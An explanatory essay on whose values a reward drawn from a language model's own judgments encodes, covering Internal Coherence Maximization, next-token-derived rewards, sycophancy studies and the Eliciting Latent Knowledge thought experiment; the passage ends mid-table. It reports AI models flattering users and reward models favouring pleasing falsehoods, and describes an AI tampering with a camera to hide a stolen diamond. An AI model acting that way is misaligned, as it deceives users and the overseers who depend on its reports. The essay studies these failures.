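# Whose values a reward drawn from a language model's own judgments encodes

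## How a model's own judgments become a reward

Much of the behaviour of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from training on comparisons, each made up of a request, two possible answers and a judgment of which answer is better. In one example from Alpaca, a public collection of requests and answers for training assistants, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle of medium difficulty. Answer A describes the puzzle as finished and attached, but nothing is attached. Answer B describes a 9 by 9 grid of 81 squares and begins to cover how to fill it in, but doesn't include a puzzle either. Developers have usually paid people to answer questions such as "Is A more helpful than B?" A language model that has only learned to predict text can also make these judgments, and a developer can train an assistant on them without any human labels. The model's judgment that A is more helpful might then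 come from the people who chose the question, from the text the model was trained on, or from its prediction of what some human reader would say.

### From text prediction to a reward

A developer first trains a neural network to predict how a very large body of writing continues from any given point. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. Given some opening words, its only output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It won't necessarily answer a question, and may instead continue with four more, because exam papers list questions one after another.

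Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it further on demonstrations of good answers, preferences between answers, rewards, or, most often, a mixture of these. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of turning preferences into rewards. Crowdworkers read several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these marks to train a reward model, which scores answers to a request. The reward model then scores new answers from the assistant, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so the assistant comes to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

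The procedure doesn't require the marks to come from people. The reward model behind Claude 2, released in 2023, learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself now ranks possible responses to produce training data, using a long document that describes the character the company wants it to have. That judge has already been post-trained and is given the developer's wishes in writing. Unsupervised elicitation, by contrast, gets labels for a task from a pretrained model without giving it any correct labels, usually with no more guidance than a one-line question.

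A model that only continues text can answer a question if it is given an unfinished sentence to complete. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model the sudoku request, both answers, and the claim that A is more helpful and harmless than B, followed by the words "I think this Claim is". They labeled the claim True if the model gave "True" a higher probability than "False" as the next word.

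### Three possible sources of the values

A reward model trained on such labels will favour some conduct over other conduct. That preference could have come from the developer's intent, meaning what the people training the assistant want it to do. They can influence the labels because they write the question and pick the comparisons.

It could also have come from the text distribution, meaning the patterns of conduct and judgment in the pretraining text, weighted by how often they occur. Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to that text, so an attitude might prevail in the labels simply because it is common.

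The remaining candidate is predicted human judgment, the model's forecast of the verdict some group of people would give. The training text contains many human verdicts, such as reviews, votes and replies to other people's replies, so predicting the text well requires predicting those verdicts. The forecast need not match the views most common in the text. For example, a model might predict the verdict of a panel of nurses quite well even though nurses wrote very little of its training text.

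The three candidates agree on many comparisons, since a right answer to a sum should beat a wrong one under any of them. They are more likely to disagree about flattery. The Decoder recounts a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins. With only two replies to choose from, at least two of the three candidates must agree, so it helps to add an invented third reply. It makes the same point as the Reddit reply, but in the rougher manner of internet forums, with an insult.

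| Candidate source | Reply it would favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's intent | The polite correction | The developer wants honesty and care for the user together |
| Text distribution | The correction with the insult | Replies in threads of this kind often run that way |
| Predicted human judgment (of the person who asked) | The praise | People tend to rate replies that side with them more highly |

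The middle row is a guess, since it depends on what such replies are usually like across a pretraining corpus. The other two rows are better supported. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Claude uses to rank responses, states one developer's intent. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and asks for attention to the user's long-term wellbeing without paternalism or dishonesty.

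*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the park case, provides evidence of how people rate replies that take their side. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The community had found against the poster in all 2,000, but eleven AI models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average. Then 2,405 participants either imagined themselves in such a dispute or discussed a real one of their own, and they rated replies that took their side as 9 to 15% higher in quality.

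The bystanders who voted and the people who were flattered give opposite verdicts, so "what people would say" depends on which people are meant. Raters also disagree in the human preference data already in use, and their overall preference for flattery is modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three such datasets by how far they agreed with the user. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which draws its annotators from five countries. Across all kinds of claim,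 the differences were small (+10.6 points at most) and ties were the most common outcome.

A model trained to predict approval can favor flattery more than one would want. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 popular misconceptions and scored them with Claude 2's reward model. A polished answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who compared the flattering answers only with explained corrections, tended to prefer the corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

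### The score that Internal Coherence Maximization uses

Wen and colleagues found that pretrained models often do no better than chance when they get one such question at a time. The models do much better when the prompt also contains labelled questions of the same kind, from which they can infer what sort of judgment comes next. The developer lacks labelled examples, so Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026, searches for a set of labels that would serve as good examples for one another.

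Write D for a set of examples together with their labels. ICM gives each such set a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, and it is a sum of log probabilities:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D)

Here xᵢ is an example, such as the sudoku claim, and yᵢ is its label. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one label when that label is hidden and all the other labelled examples are in the prompt. The term is zero if this probability is 1 and a large negative number if the probability is very low, so the sum is close to zero only if the model can predict nearly every label from the rest.

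I(D) counts contradictions using a rule the developer supplies. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. For mathematics problems, it is that two solutions with different final answers cannot both be True. The formula counts ordered pairs, so each contradictory pair counts twice. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions, and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

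Mutual predictability, as ICM measures it, conditions each label on all the others, whereas the probability of the whole label set conditions each label only on the ones before it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference by calling ICM's objective bidirectional. Because of it, a set of labels that fit together well can score highly even if the model gives the whole set a low probability. Suppose a model gives each of two labels a probability of only 0.1 on its own, but 0.9 once the other is in the prompt. The two together have a probability of 0.09, yet each counts as 0.9 in the ICM score.

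### Honesty, lying and hacked tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harmlessness. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means getting code to pass without working correctly. The probabilities below are invented because the example has no numbers, and for simplicity every label within a set gets the same probability.

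| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others (invented) | α · P(D) at α = 50 | Contradictions counted | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The label sets in the top two rows are both free of contradiction. Lying can be consistently labeled as the harmless option, and the contradiction rule contains nothing about honesty. The whole gap between −21.1 and −240.8 comes from the probabilities, which reflect what the pretrained model associates with the word "harmless". If the model gave the inverted labels a probability of 0.9, as it does the ordinary ones, the two sets would tie and the search would not favor honesty.

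The all-True labels in the bottom row score highest in this example, despite their contradictions, because a prompt in which every answer is True makes another True very easy to predict. A larger dataset would not change this. Compared with the sensible labels, each all-True label gains about 2.7 points from being easier to predict and loses 1 point to contradictions, however many such pairs of claims there are. The contradiction penalty would need more weight, which means a smaller α. With these probabilities, the sensible labels score higher only when α is below about 18.5.

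Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice. Maximising U(D) alone left substantial contradictions in their labels, so they added a separate step to repair them. When the search finds a contradictory pair, it lists the ways of labelling the two examples that the rule permits, calculates U(D) for each, and selects the one with the highest value. For claims 1 and 2, it uses the model's own probabilities to choose between True/False and False/True.

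The paper's prose describes the repair as choosing the best consistent combination, but its pseudocode adopts that combination only if U(D) rises. With the invented numbers, this condition would leave the four Trues in place. Removing them lowers the score from −14.3 to −21.1, so no series of repairs that each raise the score can do it. An unconditional repair would remove them. This problem may well not arise with real probabilities, and the contradiction rule clearly matters on real data. When Wen and colleagues dropped the rule, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every example, whereas this rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

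### How the search runs

Scoring every possible set of labels is infeasible, because the 2,048 training examples that Wen and colleagues used from Alpaca can be labelled in 2^2048 ways. ICM instead builds one set step by step. Its search is modelled on simulated annealing, which accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck, and fewer later.

The search begins by giving random labels to a few examples, typically eight. These are enough to show the model what form the task takes, and the search can correct them later. Without any labels, the model has no context and guesses, but if every example starts with a random label, the noise leaves the search stuck on a poor set of labels. Even when Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

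Each step then goes as follows.

1. The search draws an example, which may be new or may already have a label. New examples with a logical connection to labelled ones, such as the reverse of a comparison already in the set, get a much higher chance of selection (a factor of 100, for instance).
2. The model sees all the other labelled examples, and the example takes whichever label the model finds more probable.
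3. The search repairs any contradictions that the new label has caused.
4. It compares U(D) before and after. If the score has risen, the change stands. If the score has fallen by some amount Δ, the change still stands with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and declines as the steps go by.

Repairing the labels before checking the score matters because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones that agree with each other. If the search checked the score first, it would tend to reject the new label. Repairing first gives the search a chance to correct the wrong labels instead.

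Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9, and adding it leaves the other labels exactly as predictable as they were. At α = 50, the new label lowers U(D) by about 5.3, because every additional label adds a negative term to the sum. The search keeps it 59% of the time at the first step and less than 2% of the time at the thousandth, when the temperature T has fallen to about 1.3. By then, a new label generally has to make the others more predictable to be accepted. A large α tends to give better labels, but it also makes the search reject so many that it becomes very slow, so Wen and colleagues sometimes lower α to 20 or 30. They report two to four steps per example on average.

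It is less clear how much of ICM is necessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues divided it into five components: prompts with randomly labelled examples, reuse of the model's predictions as examples in the next round, a preference for reusing confident predictions, the contradiction rule, and the explicit optimisation of mutual predictability. They tested simple methods built from the first four. Reusing predictions and enforcing the contradiction rule contributed most, and a method with only those two performed close to training on the benchmarks' own labels. They note that mutual predictability may still have an indirect effect in that method, since each new label comes from a prompt full of earlier ones.

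They also complained that the method takes too much computation. Every step needs a fresh pass through the model for each example labelled so far, so the total number of passes grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a model of 70 billion parameters took them hours on four high-end processors. Long texts are also a problem, because all the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt and a single example from a commercial training set can run to thousands of tokens.

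For data of that kind, Wen and colleagues devised a variant that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning, which is further training on the labelled examples. The pretrained model first labels everything without examples. In each group of logically connected claims, the procedure keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. This repair is always applied, so the labels cannot all remain True. The procedure then divides the data at random into several parts, keeping connected claims together. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other parts, has that copy relabel the part it has not seen, and repairs contradictions again. The next round of fine-tuning uses the merged new labels. This is an approximation, because each label depends on most of the other labels instead of all of them, but a few training runs replace thousands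 of very long prompts, and the relabelling can run in parallel.

Either version produces a labelled dataset. As usual, the developer then trains a reward model on the labels and an assistant on the reward model's scores. Wen and colleagues went on to do this with a commercial-scale chat assistant.

### Where the developer enters

People still influence a model trained without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short post about the work on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not remove the need for human input, such as a task description, because it gives only limited control over what the resulting model does.

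Values can enter most obviously through the wording of the question. For their chat assistant, Wen and colleagues asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Replacing "harmless" with "profitable" in the four-claim example might well reverse the labels, even with the same rule, search and model. Someone who had been replicating the method credited much of its success to these "semantic anchors" and the contradiction rule, in a comment on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post that announced it. Even spacing can affect the results. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the original prompts ended in a stray space, after which the Llama models they were using mostly predict a number, and that removing it improved the results.

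A word like "helpful" conveys little of what a developer may want from it. Askell and colleagues take several pages to explain what they mean by helpfulness, while a one-line question relies entirely on the concept the model already has. Wen and colleagues propose specifying more of what the developer wants by using ICM to label which response better follows each principle in a written constitution. They add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets each principle as its writers intended.

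The model may also label by a more noticeable feature than the one specified in the prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests several methods on data with two competing features. On a set of political statements, prompting for the speaker's political stance did produce labels for stance. On a set of online comments, the prompt specified sexual explicitness, but with all methods but one, the labels followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

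The developer also chooses the examples. ICM can only label the comparisons it receives, and if none of them compares a flattering answer with a correct one, the labels don't show how to judge flattery and the reward model has to extrapolate. The mix of examples also matters, and in the standard benchmarks people arranged it deliberately. Shrivastava and colleagues describe these benchmarks as idealised, with True and False in roughly equal numbers, an objectively right answer for each example, and no feature more conspicuous than the one the researchers are looking for.

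The contradiction rule is harmless for comparisons, since "not both" gives no hint as to which answer is better. On TruthfulQA, however, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule was based on the benchmark's correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to share a label if their correct labels matched, and had to differ if those differed. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all with the same correct label. The rule therefore requires the search to label these four either all true or all false. They cannot all be true, so "all false" is the easy choice, even if the model could not judge any single answer correctly.

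Finally, a developer's own judgment can enter through the decision about when to stop the search. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. To stop at the peak, a developer would have to know which labels were right.

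## What theory says the reward can depend on

A developer's question, examples, contradiction rule and stopping point all influence ICM, but its score contains only the pretrained model's probabilities and a count of contradictions. No term measures how well the labels match what the developer wants, so even labels that match perfectly score well only if the model also assigns them high probability.

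### The most predictable labels win

When two sets of labels are both free of contradiction, the method chooses the one with the higher P(D), as in the example of honesty and lying. The contradiction rule excludes few criteria, because any criterion that ranks answers consistently satisfies it, including length, politeness or flattery. Wen and colleagues make this point about earlier methods that relied on consistency alone, citing Farquhar and colleagues' argument that many prominent features besides knowledge satisfy such rules.

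Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is more truthful and has 100 comparisons to label. One consistent way of labelling them follows what is true, and another follows what raters like. They differ only on contested comparisons, where raters prefer a pleasing falsehood. Let the model give a probability of 0.9 to every label in the raters' set when it sees the other 99. In the truth set, let it give 0.95 to each label on an uncontested comparison but only 0.6 on a contested one, perhaps because so many people get those questions wrong. (Both sets have the same labels on uncontested comparisons, but the probabilities can differ because the rest of the prompt does.)

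In an invented example with 10 contested comparisons, P(D) for the truth set is 90 × ln 0.95 + 10 × ln 0.6, or about −9.7. For the raters' set it is 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5, so the truth set scores higher.

| Contested comparisons out of 100 | P(D) for "what is true" | P(D) for "what raters like" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.7 | −10.5 | Truth |
| 11 | −10.2 | −10.5 | Truth |
| 12 | −10.6 | −10.5 | Raters |
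| 20 | −14.3 | −10.5 | Raters |

The winner changes between 11 and 12 contested comparisons, although the model, the question and the rule stay the same. If these are the only two candidate sets, every contested label changes at once, because the score picks a whole set instead of dividing the labels in proportion. Collecting more data with the same mix wouldn't change the winner, since it would multiply both scores by the same factor. The result of a real search would probably change more gradually, because the probabilities would shift as the mix in the prompt changed, and the search might stop at some mixture of the two sets.

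Still, the reward model in this example has to extrapolate to flattery if the developer includes no contested comparisons, but if there are too many, it may learn from the labels to prefer a pleasing falsehood.

### Predictable labels need not be common ones

The most predictable labels don't always express the most common views, as an example about sauces from Qiu and colleagues shows. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Of that 70%, half have mustard on burgers and half have something else. Whatever they have on burgers, half have ketchup on fries and half have something else. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most common pair of choices, at 30% against 17.5% for each other pair.

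ICM would favour mayonnaise even more strongly. Anyone who has it on burgers also has it on fries, so each answer has a probability of 1 given the other, while mustard and ketchup predict each other only half the time. These conditional probabilities would be the same if mayonnaise eaters made up 2% of people instead of 30%. A small group whose opinions strongly predict each other can therefore outscore a large group whose opinions are less closely linked, provided the search reaches the small group's answers. The labels may therefore not simply reflect the text distribution.

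Philosophers have long argued about coherence as a test of moral beliefs. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state someone reaches by revising principles and judgments about particular cases until they no longer conflict. Qiu and colleagues treat reflective equilibrium as a forerunner of their theory, and they note a dispute over whether it is circular for beliefs to support each other, as ICM's labels do.

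Their own explanation of why such methods find correct answers is that the supervision happened earlier, in pretraining. They prove a bound for a set of labels that takes B bits to describe using the model's probabilities. If N of the examples have known correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ

|accuracy on everything − accuracy on the N examples| ≤ √[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Labels with a short description are thus less likely to fit the known examples but be wrong elsewhere. Unsupervised elicitation has no known examples (N = 0), so the bound gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues address this by treating the pretraining text as the known examples. They conjecture, with a heuristic argument but no proof, that maximising coherence alone then amounts to fitting those examples with a penalty for long descriptions.

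In this theory, "accuracy" means agreement with whatever process generated the data. This matters for questions of value because, if the verdicts in the pretraining text came largely from people who enjoy flattery, labels that favour flattery count as accurate.

Qiu and colleagues also have some evidence that coherence can favour truth over plausibility. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing", then scored both with a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters. The deceptive solutions got higher probabilities when scored individually, but the honest ones scored higher on how much solutions on the same topic helped to predict each other. This is encouraging for mathematics, where separate wrong solutions tend to contain different errors. Coherence gives less protection against a preference for flattery, because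 that produces the same kind of error every time.

### A reward from next-token scores

A language model can also provide a reward without being asked to judge anything. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives one from the scores that the model uses to pick the next token.

For a text s, a model computes a score f(s, a) for every possible next token a, and converts the scores into probabilities:

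π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(f(s, a′)/β)

The sum runs over all possible tokens a′, and β is a temperature, usually 1. Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that chooses its actions by the same formula. This agent maximises its total reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and β sets the size of the bonus. In place of f it has Q(s, a), the total it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally from then on. The value of being in situation s is V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β). The two are related by the soft Bellman equation, in which s′ is the situation after the action:

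Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

The action is worth its immediate reward r plus the value of wherever it leads. Anyone who knows Q can therefore recover the reward as Q(s, a) − V(s′). Li and colleagues put the language model's scores in the place of Q. Because f(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s), this gives a reward for each token:

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole answer, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next token, which leaves

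R(answer) = β log π(answer | request) + V(request)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so when two answers to that request are compared, the one the model is more likely to write counts as better.

Li and colleagues justify this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that whoever produced the behaviour was pursuing the reward well. Their version finds the Q that maximises the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over all the tokens in a dataset. When a model's scores are used as Q, each term is β times the log probability of the token that came next. Pretraining maximises that sum, so a model trained to predict a corpus has already solved the inverse problem for that corpus.

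The algebra is sound, but the interpretation depends on who wrote the corpus. Li and colleagues assume an expert who, apart from the deliberate randomness, chooses every token optimally for one unknown true reward. A web corpus comes from millions of people with different purposes, including spammers and novelists writing dialogue for dishonest characters. Treating them all as one expert means that any common behaviour counts as highly rewarded because it is common.

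The paper's theorems depend on this assumption. In one, Li and colleagues prove that the probability of preferring one answer to another differs between the recovered reward and the true one by at most βHε/2, where H is the length of the answers in tokens. Here ε is the largest gap between the model's log probability and the expert's, over every token in every context. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with β = 1 and answers of 100 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.02. The model's probability for every token, however rare, would have to be within about 2% of the expert's.

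Another theorem concerns training on the reward. A model that imitates an expert token by token can make an early mistake and then have to continue a text the expert would never have produced. The upper bound on its shortfall in true reward grows with H²ε, while the bound for a model that maximises the recovered reward grows only with Hε. This is a better guarantee, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual shortfall is smaller.

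Such training can also change whose conduct the model reproduces. If 60% of the answers to some question in a corpus are "yes" and 40% are "no", a pretrained model would roughly reproduce that split. The trained model in the theorem always gives the answer with the highest reward, which is the most probable one, so it would answer "yes" every time. Li and colleagues warn more generally that a model could reward itself for outputs that match its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

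### What the experiments with this reward test

On RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, the method picked the preferred answer 70.2% of the time. The best method that asked the same model for a judgment reached 64.6%, and the best of four reward models trained on preference data reached 70.1%. The method's accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but close to the 50% expected from random guessing on code (53.2%) and on the pairs classed as hard (49.4%).

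These figures are weak evidence about the values in pretraining text, because the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. If it was more likely to write safe answers than unsafe ones, that was presumably because its developers had trained it that way. Li and colleagues also applied the method to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used its own scores as the reward for further training. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, but this result doesn't bear directly on values, because mathematics problems have right answers.

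The reward in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. In some experiments they multiplied the reward by 0.95 for each further token, which put about 95% of the weight on the first 60 tokens. On RM-Bench they used a slightly steeper decline with a floor of 3%. With unequal weights the V terms no longer cancel, so the reward depends on V as well as on the probability of the answer. Next-token training doesn't determine V, because adding the same number to all the scores in a given context changes V but leaves every probability the same.

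In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the derivation but object that the reward measures how likely a line of reasoning is, not whether it is sound, a problem they call "mimetic bias". They sample many solutions to a problem, keep those that pass a check on the outcome, and penalise the model for departing from what the successful solutions have in common. They report gains of 8.5 to 14.2% in reasoning accuracy over standard rewards of this kind. It is hard to see what could serve as this check when the question is how blunt an answer should be.

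### Conduct and verdicts

Li and colleagues' reward reflects what people write, while ICM's labels reflect what people call good. The two can differ because people often condemn things they do. Internet forums, for example, contain many insults and many complaints about insults, and a model that predicts forums well must predict both.

In the park example, one correction is polite and the other contains an insult. If a pretrained model is twice as likely to write the insulting version, then with β = 1 the next-token reward favours that version by ln 2, or about 0.69. The same model might well give "True" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether the polite version is more helpful. Both numbers could accurately reflect the training text. The text can thus supply at least two sets of values, one from how people behave and one from how they judge behaviour, and the developer picks between them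 by choosing a method.

The line between the two is not absolute, since people also pass judgment in writing. Li and colleagues point out that a common grading method is a special case of their formula. The method prompts the model with a question, an answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is correct. It uses the log probability of "Yes" as the reward, so a verdict is the most likely continuation of the prompt.

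The next-token reward also depends on whose writing the prompt calls for. In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, put descriptions of four fields in front of the request, and tested each version of the reward on preferences from all four. With the description for academia, the reward agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences and 52.6% of entertainment preferences. With the description for entertainment, it agreed with 72.1% of entertainment preferences and 30.4% of academic ones. This was again a post-trained model, which follows such descriptions more readily than a pretrained one might, but the result shows that a few words from the developer can greatly change whose preferences a reward expresses.

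### The human simulator and the direct translator

Asking a model for verdicts also leaves unclear whether its answers reflect what it represents as true or what it expects people to say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through a purely factual version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system considers many possible sequences of actions, and a predictor works out what the security camera would show after each one. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to videos they would rate highly.

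Some sequences of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without accounting for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

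They describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's picture of the situation and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents the diamond as being in a robber's bag, the answer is that the diamond has gone.
- The human simulator takes the video and the actions and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the camera still shows a diamond, the answer is that the diamond is safe.

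In the simple cases both give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. If the people who supplied the answers ever made a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

Extra terms in the training objective might favour the direct translator, but they are hard to design. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, as a direct translator's answers should. But a human simulator can also pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible after seeing the video.

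The distinction applies fairly directly when a comparison depends on a fact. In the sudoku example, a hurried reader might prefer the answer that mentions an attached puzzle, and a human simulator of that reader would too. A direct translator would take into account that nothing is attached. Likewise, in the example with 100 comparisons, the truth set contains a direct translator's labels and the raters' set contains a human simulator's. ICM removes one pressure towards simulation, since nobody supplies fallible labels for the task. But the model has learned to predict a vast number of human verdicts in its pretraining text, including mistaken ones. Coherence doesn't rule out simulation either, because a simulated person's verdicts can be perfectly consistent.

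The analogy fits values less well. Christiano and colleagues chose questions that are not "philosophically fraught" and that concern objective properties of the world. There is a fact about where the diamond is, whatever anyone believes, but it is much less clear that there is a fact about whether a blunt correction is better than a gentle one, apart from what people think or would think about it. If there isn't, a direct translator has nothing to translate, and the remaining choice is whether to simulate the person who asked, a bystander, a moral philosopher, or one of them after a week's reflection.

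Many comparisons involve both fact and judgment. Whether a medical answer is correct is a matter of fact, but how much it should frighten the patient is at least partly a matter of judgment. A combined method could translate the facts and then predict what well-informed people would think of them. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues want for the SmartVault, where people learn from the reporter what happened to the diamond and decide whether they like it. Neither ICM nor the next-token reward separates these steps. ICM assigns a single label to "more helpful and harmless", which might rest on a fact the model knows, on a prediction of what readers would approve of, or on both.

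### Whether a predictor learns human values

Some researchers think a good predictor would contain something better than a forecast of approval. John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asks whether a system would learn the concept of human values just by predicting the world, and whether later training could use that concept.

Wentworth considers a simulation of some people that tracks every molecule. It contains all the information about their values, but nobody could find the values in it, much less use them as a goal. Trees are just as hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often represent trees simply, for instance in the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest, such as the exact position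 of every molecule in the bark. Any system with limited capacity needs such summaries.

The argument extends to values on the grounds that "human" is a natural abstraction much as "tree" is, and people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. In the post, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

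The next step is to get a system to use that representation. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values, and a powerful learner might model that proxy instead by learning how the raters behave. Wentworth hoped that using the model's existing concept of human values would be the easiest way to do well on the data, so that the concept would become "a proxy for our proxy". This would require data good enough to point to the concept but too poor to reveal how people had produced the data. Wentworth doubted that such data necessarily exists, and put the chance of success at 10 to 20% for this step and about 10% for the whole path in the short term.

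One reply on the forum where Wentworth posted the argument illustrates it with a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points to two power outlets. You'd conclude that the stranger means "power outlets" rather than "places not to touch with a screwdriver", although both descriptions fit. Similarly, ICM relies on a few labels to suggest a concept to the model, and the concept that comes most readily determines the remaining labels.

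The same reply distinguishes two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection. The reply's writer doubted that this is a natural abstraction and admitted being unable to recognise it from ten examples. The second is what people ordinarily mean by the term. A model will certainly learn this meaning from text, and one could look for it just by giving the model the words. But ordinary usage is contradictory and full of displays of virtue, so an AI system that pursued it might do little to make anyone's life better. A one-line question about which answer is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" relies on ordinary meanings of this kind.

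Another reply restates Wentworth's argument in terms of how many labels a learner needs. If values are simple to describe once a system has a good model of the world, plentiful unlabelled data reduces the number of labels required. According to this reply, it can't reduce the number to zero, because something still has to connect the data to human values. If a model had 1,000 equally plausible ways of sorting a set of comparisons, ten well-chosen True/False labels could in principle single out one, since ten such labels distinguish 1,024 possibilities. ICM has no such labels and must rely on the wording of the question.

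Wentworth later wrote that the original post confidently claimed only that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, a subtlety he said nearly everyone had missed. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about random collections of atoms. It is much less certain that the values themselves are natural abstractions, because they vary far more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. On this narrower reading, a pretrained model would reliably have the concepts needed to understand a dispute about flattery or honesty, but it might represent several different verdicts, each held by a different group of people.

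## Agreement with human labels

Most of the evidence for unsupervised elicitation comes from benchmarks. Researchers hide the gold labels (the ones the benchmark counts as correct), let the method produce labels, and count how often the two agree. If a pretrained model represents the verdicts of several groups, the agreement rate measures only how well the labels match one group's verdicts. The gold label on a mathematics benchmark reflects a right answer, while on a question about helpfulness it may reflect the votes of four crowdworkers. The same agreement rate can therefore have different implications for whose values a reward encodes.

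### Four benchmarks and the source of their labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA, on Alpaca and on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems for which the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. They added a task in which the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. They used between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples for the three standard benchmarks. They gave ICM's labels to a pretrained Llama 3.1 model, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and measured its accuracy on separate test questions. They compared this with the model's accuracy when it learned from human or benchmark labels, and when it learned from GPT-4o's labels.

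| Benchmark | Source of the gold label | Accuracy with ICM labels | With human or gold labels | With GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's writers | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
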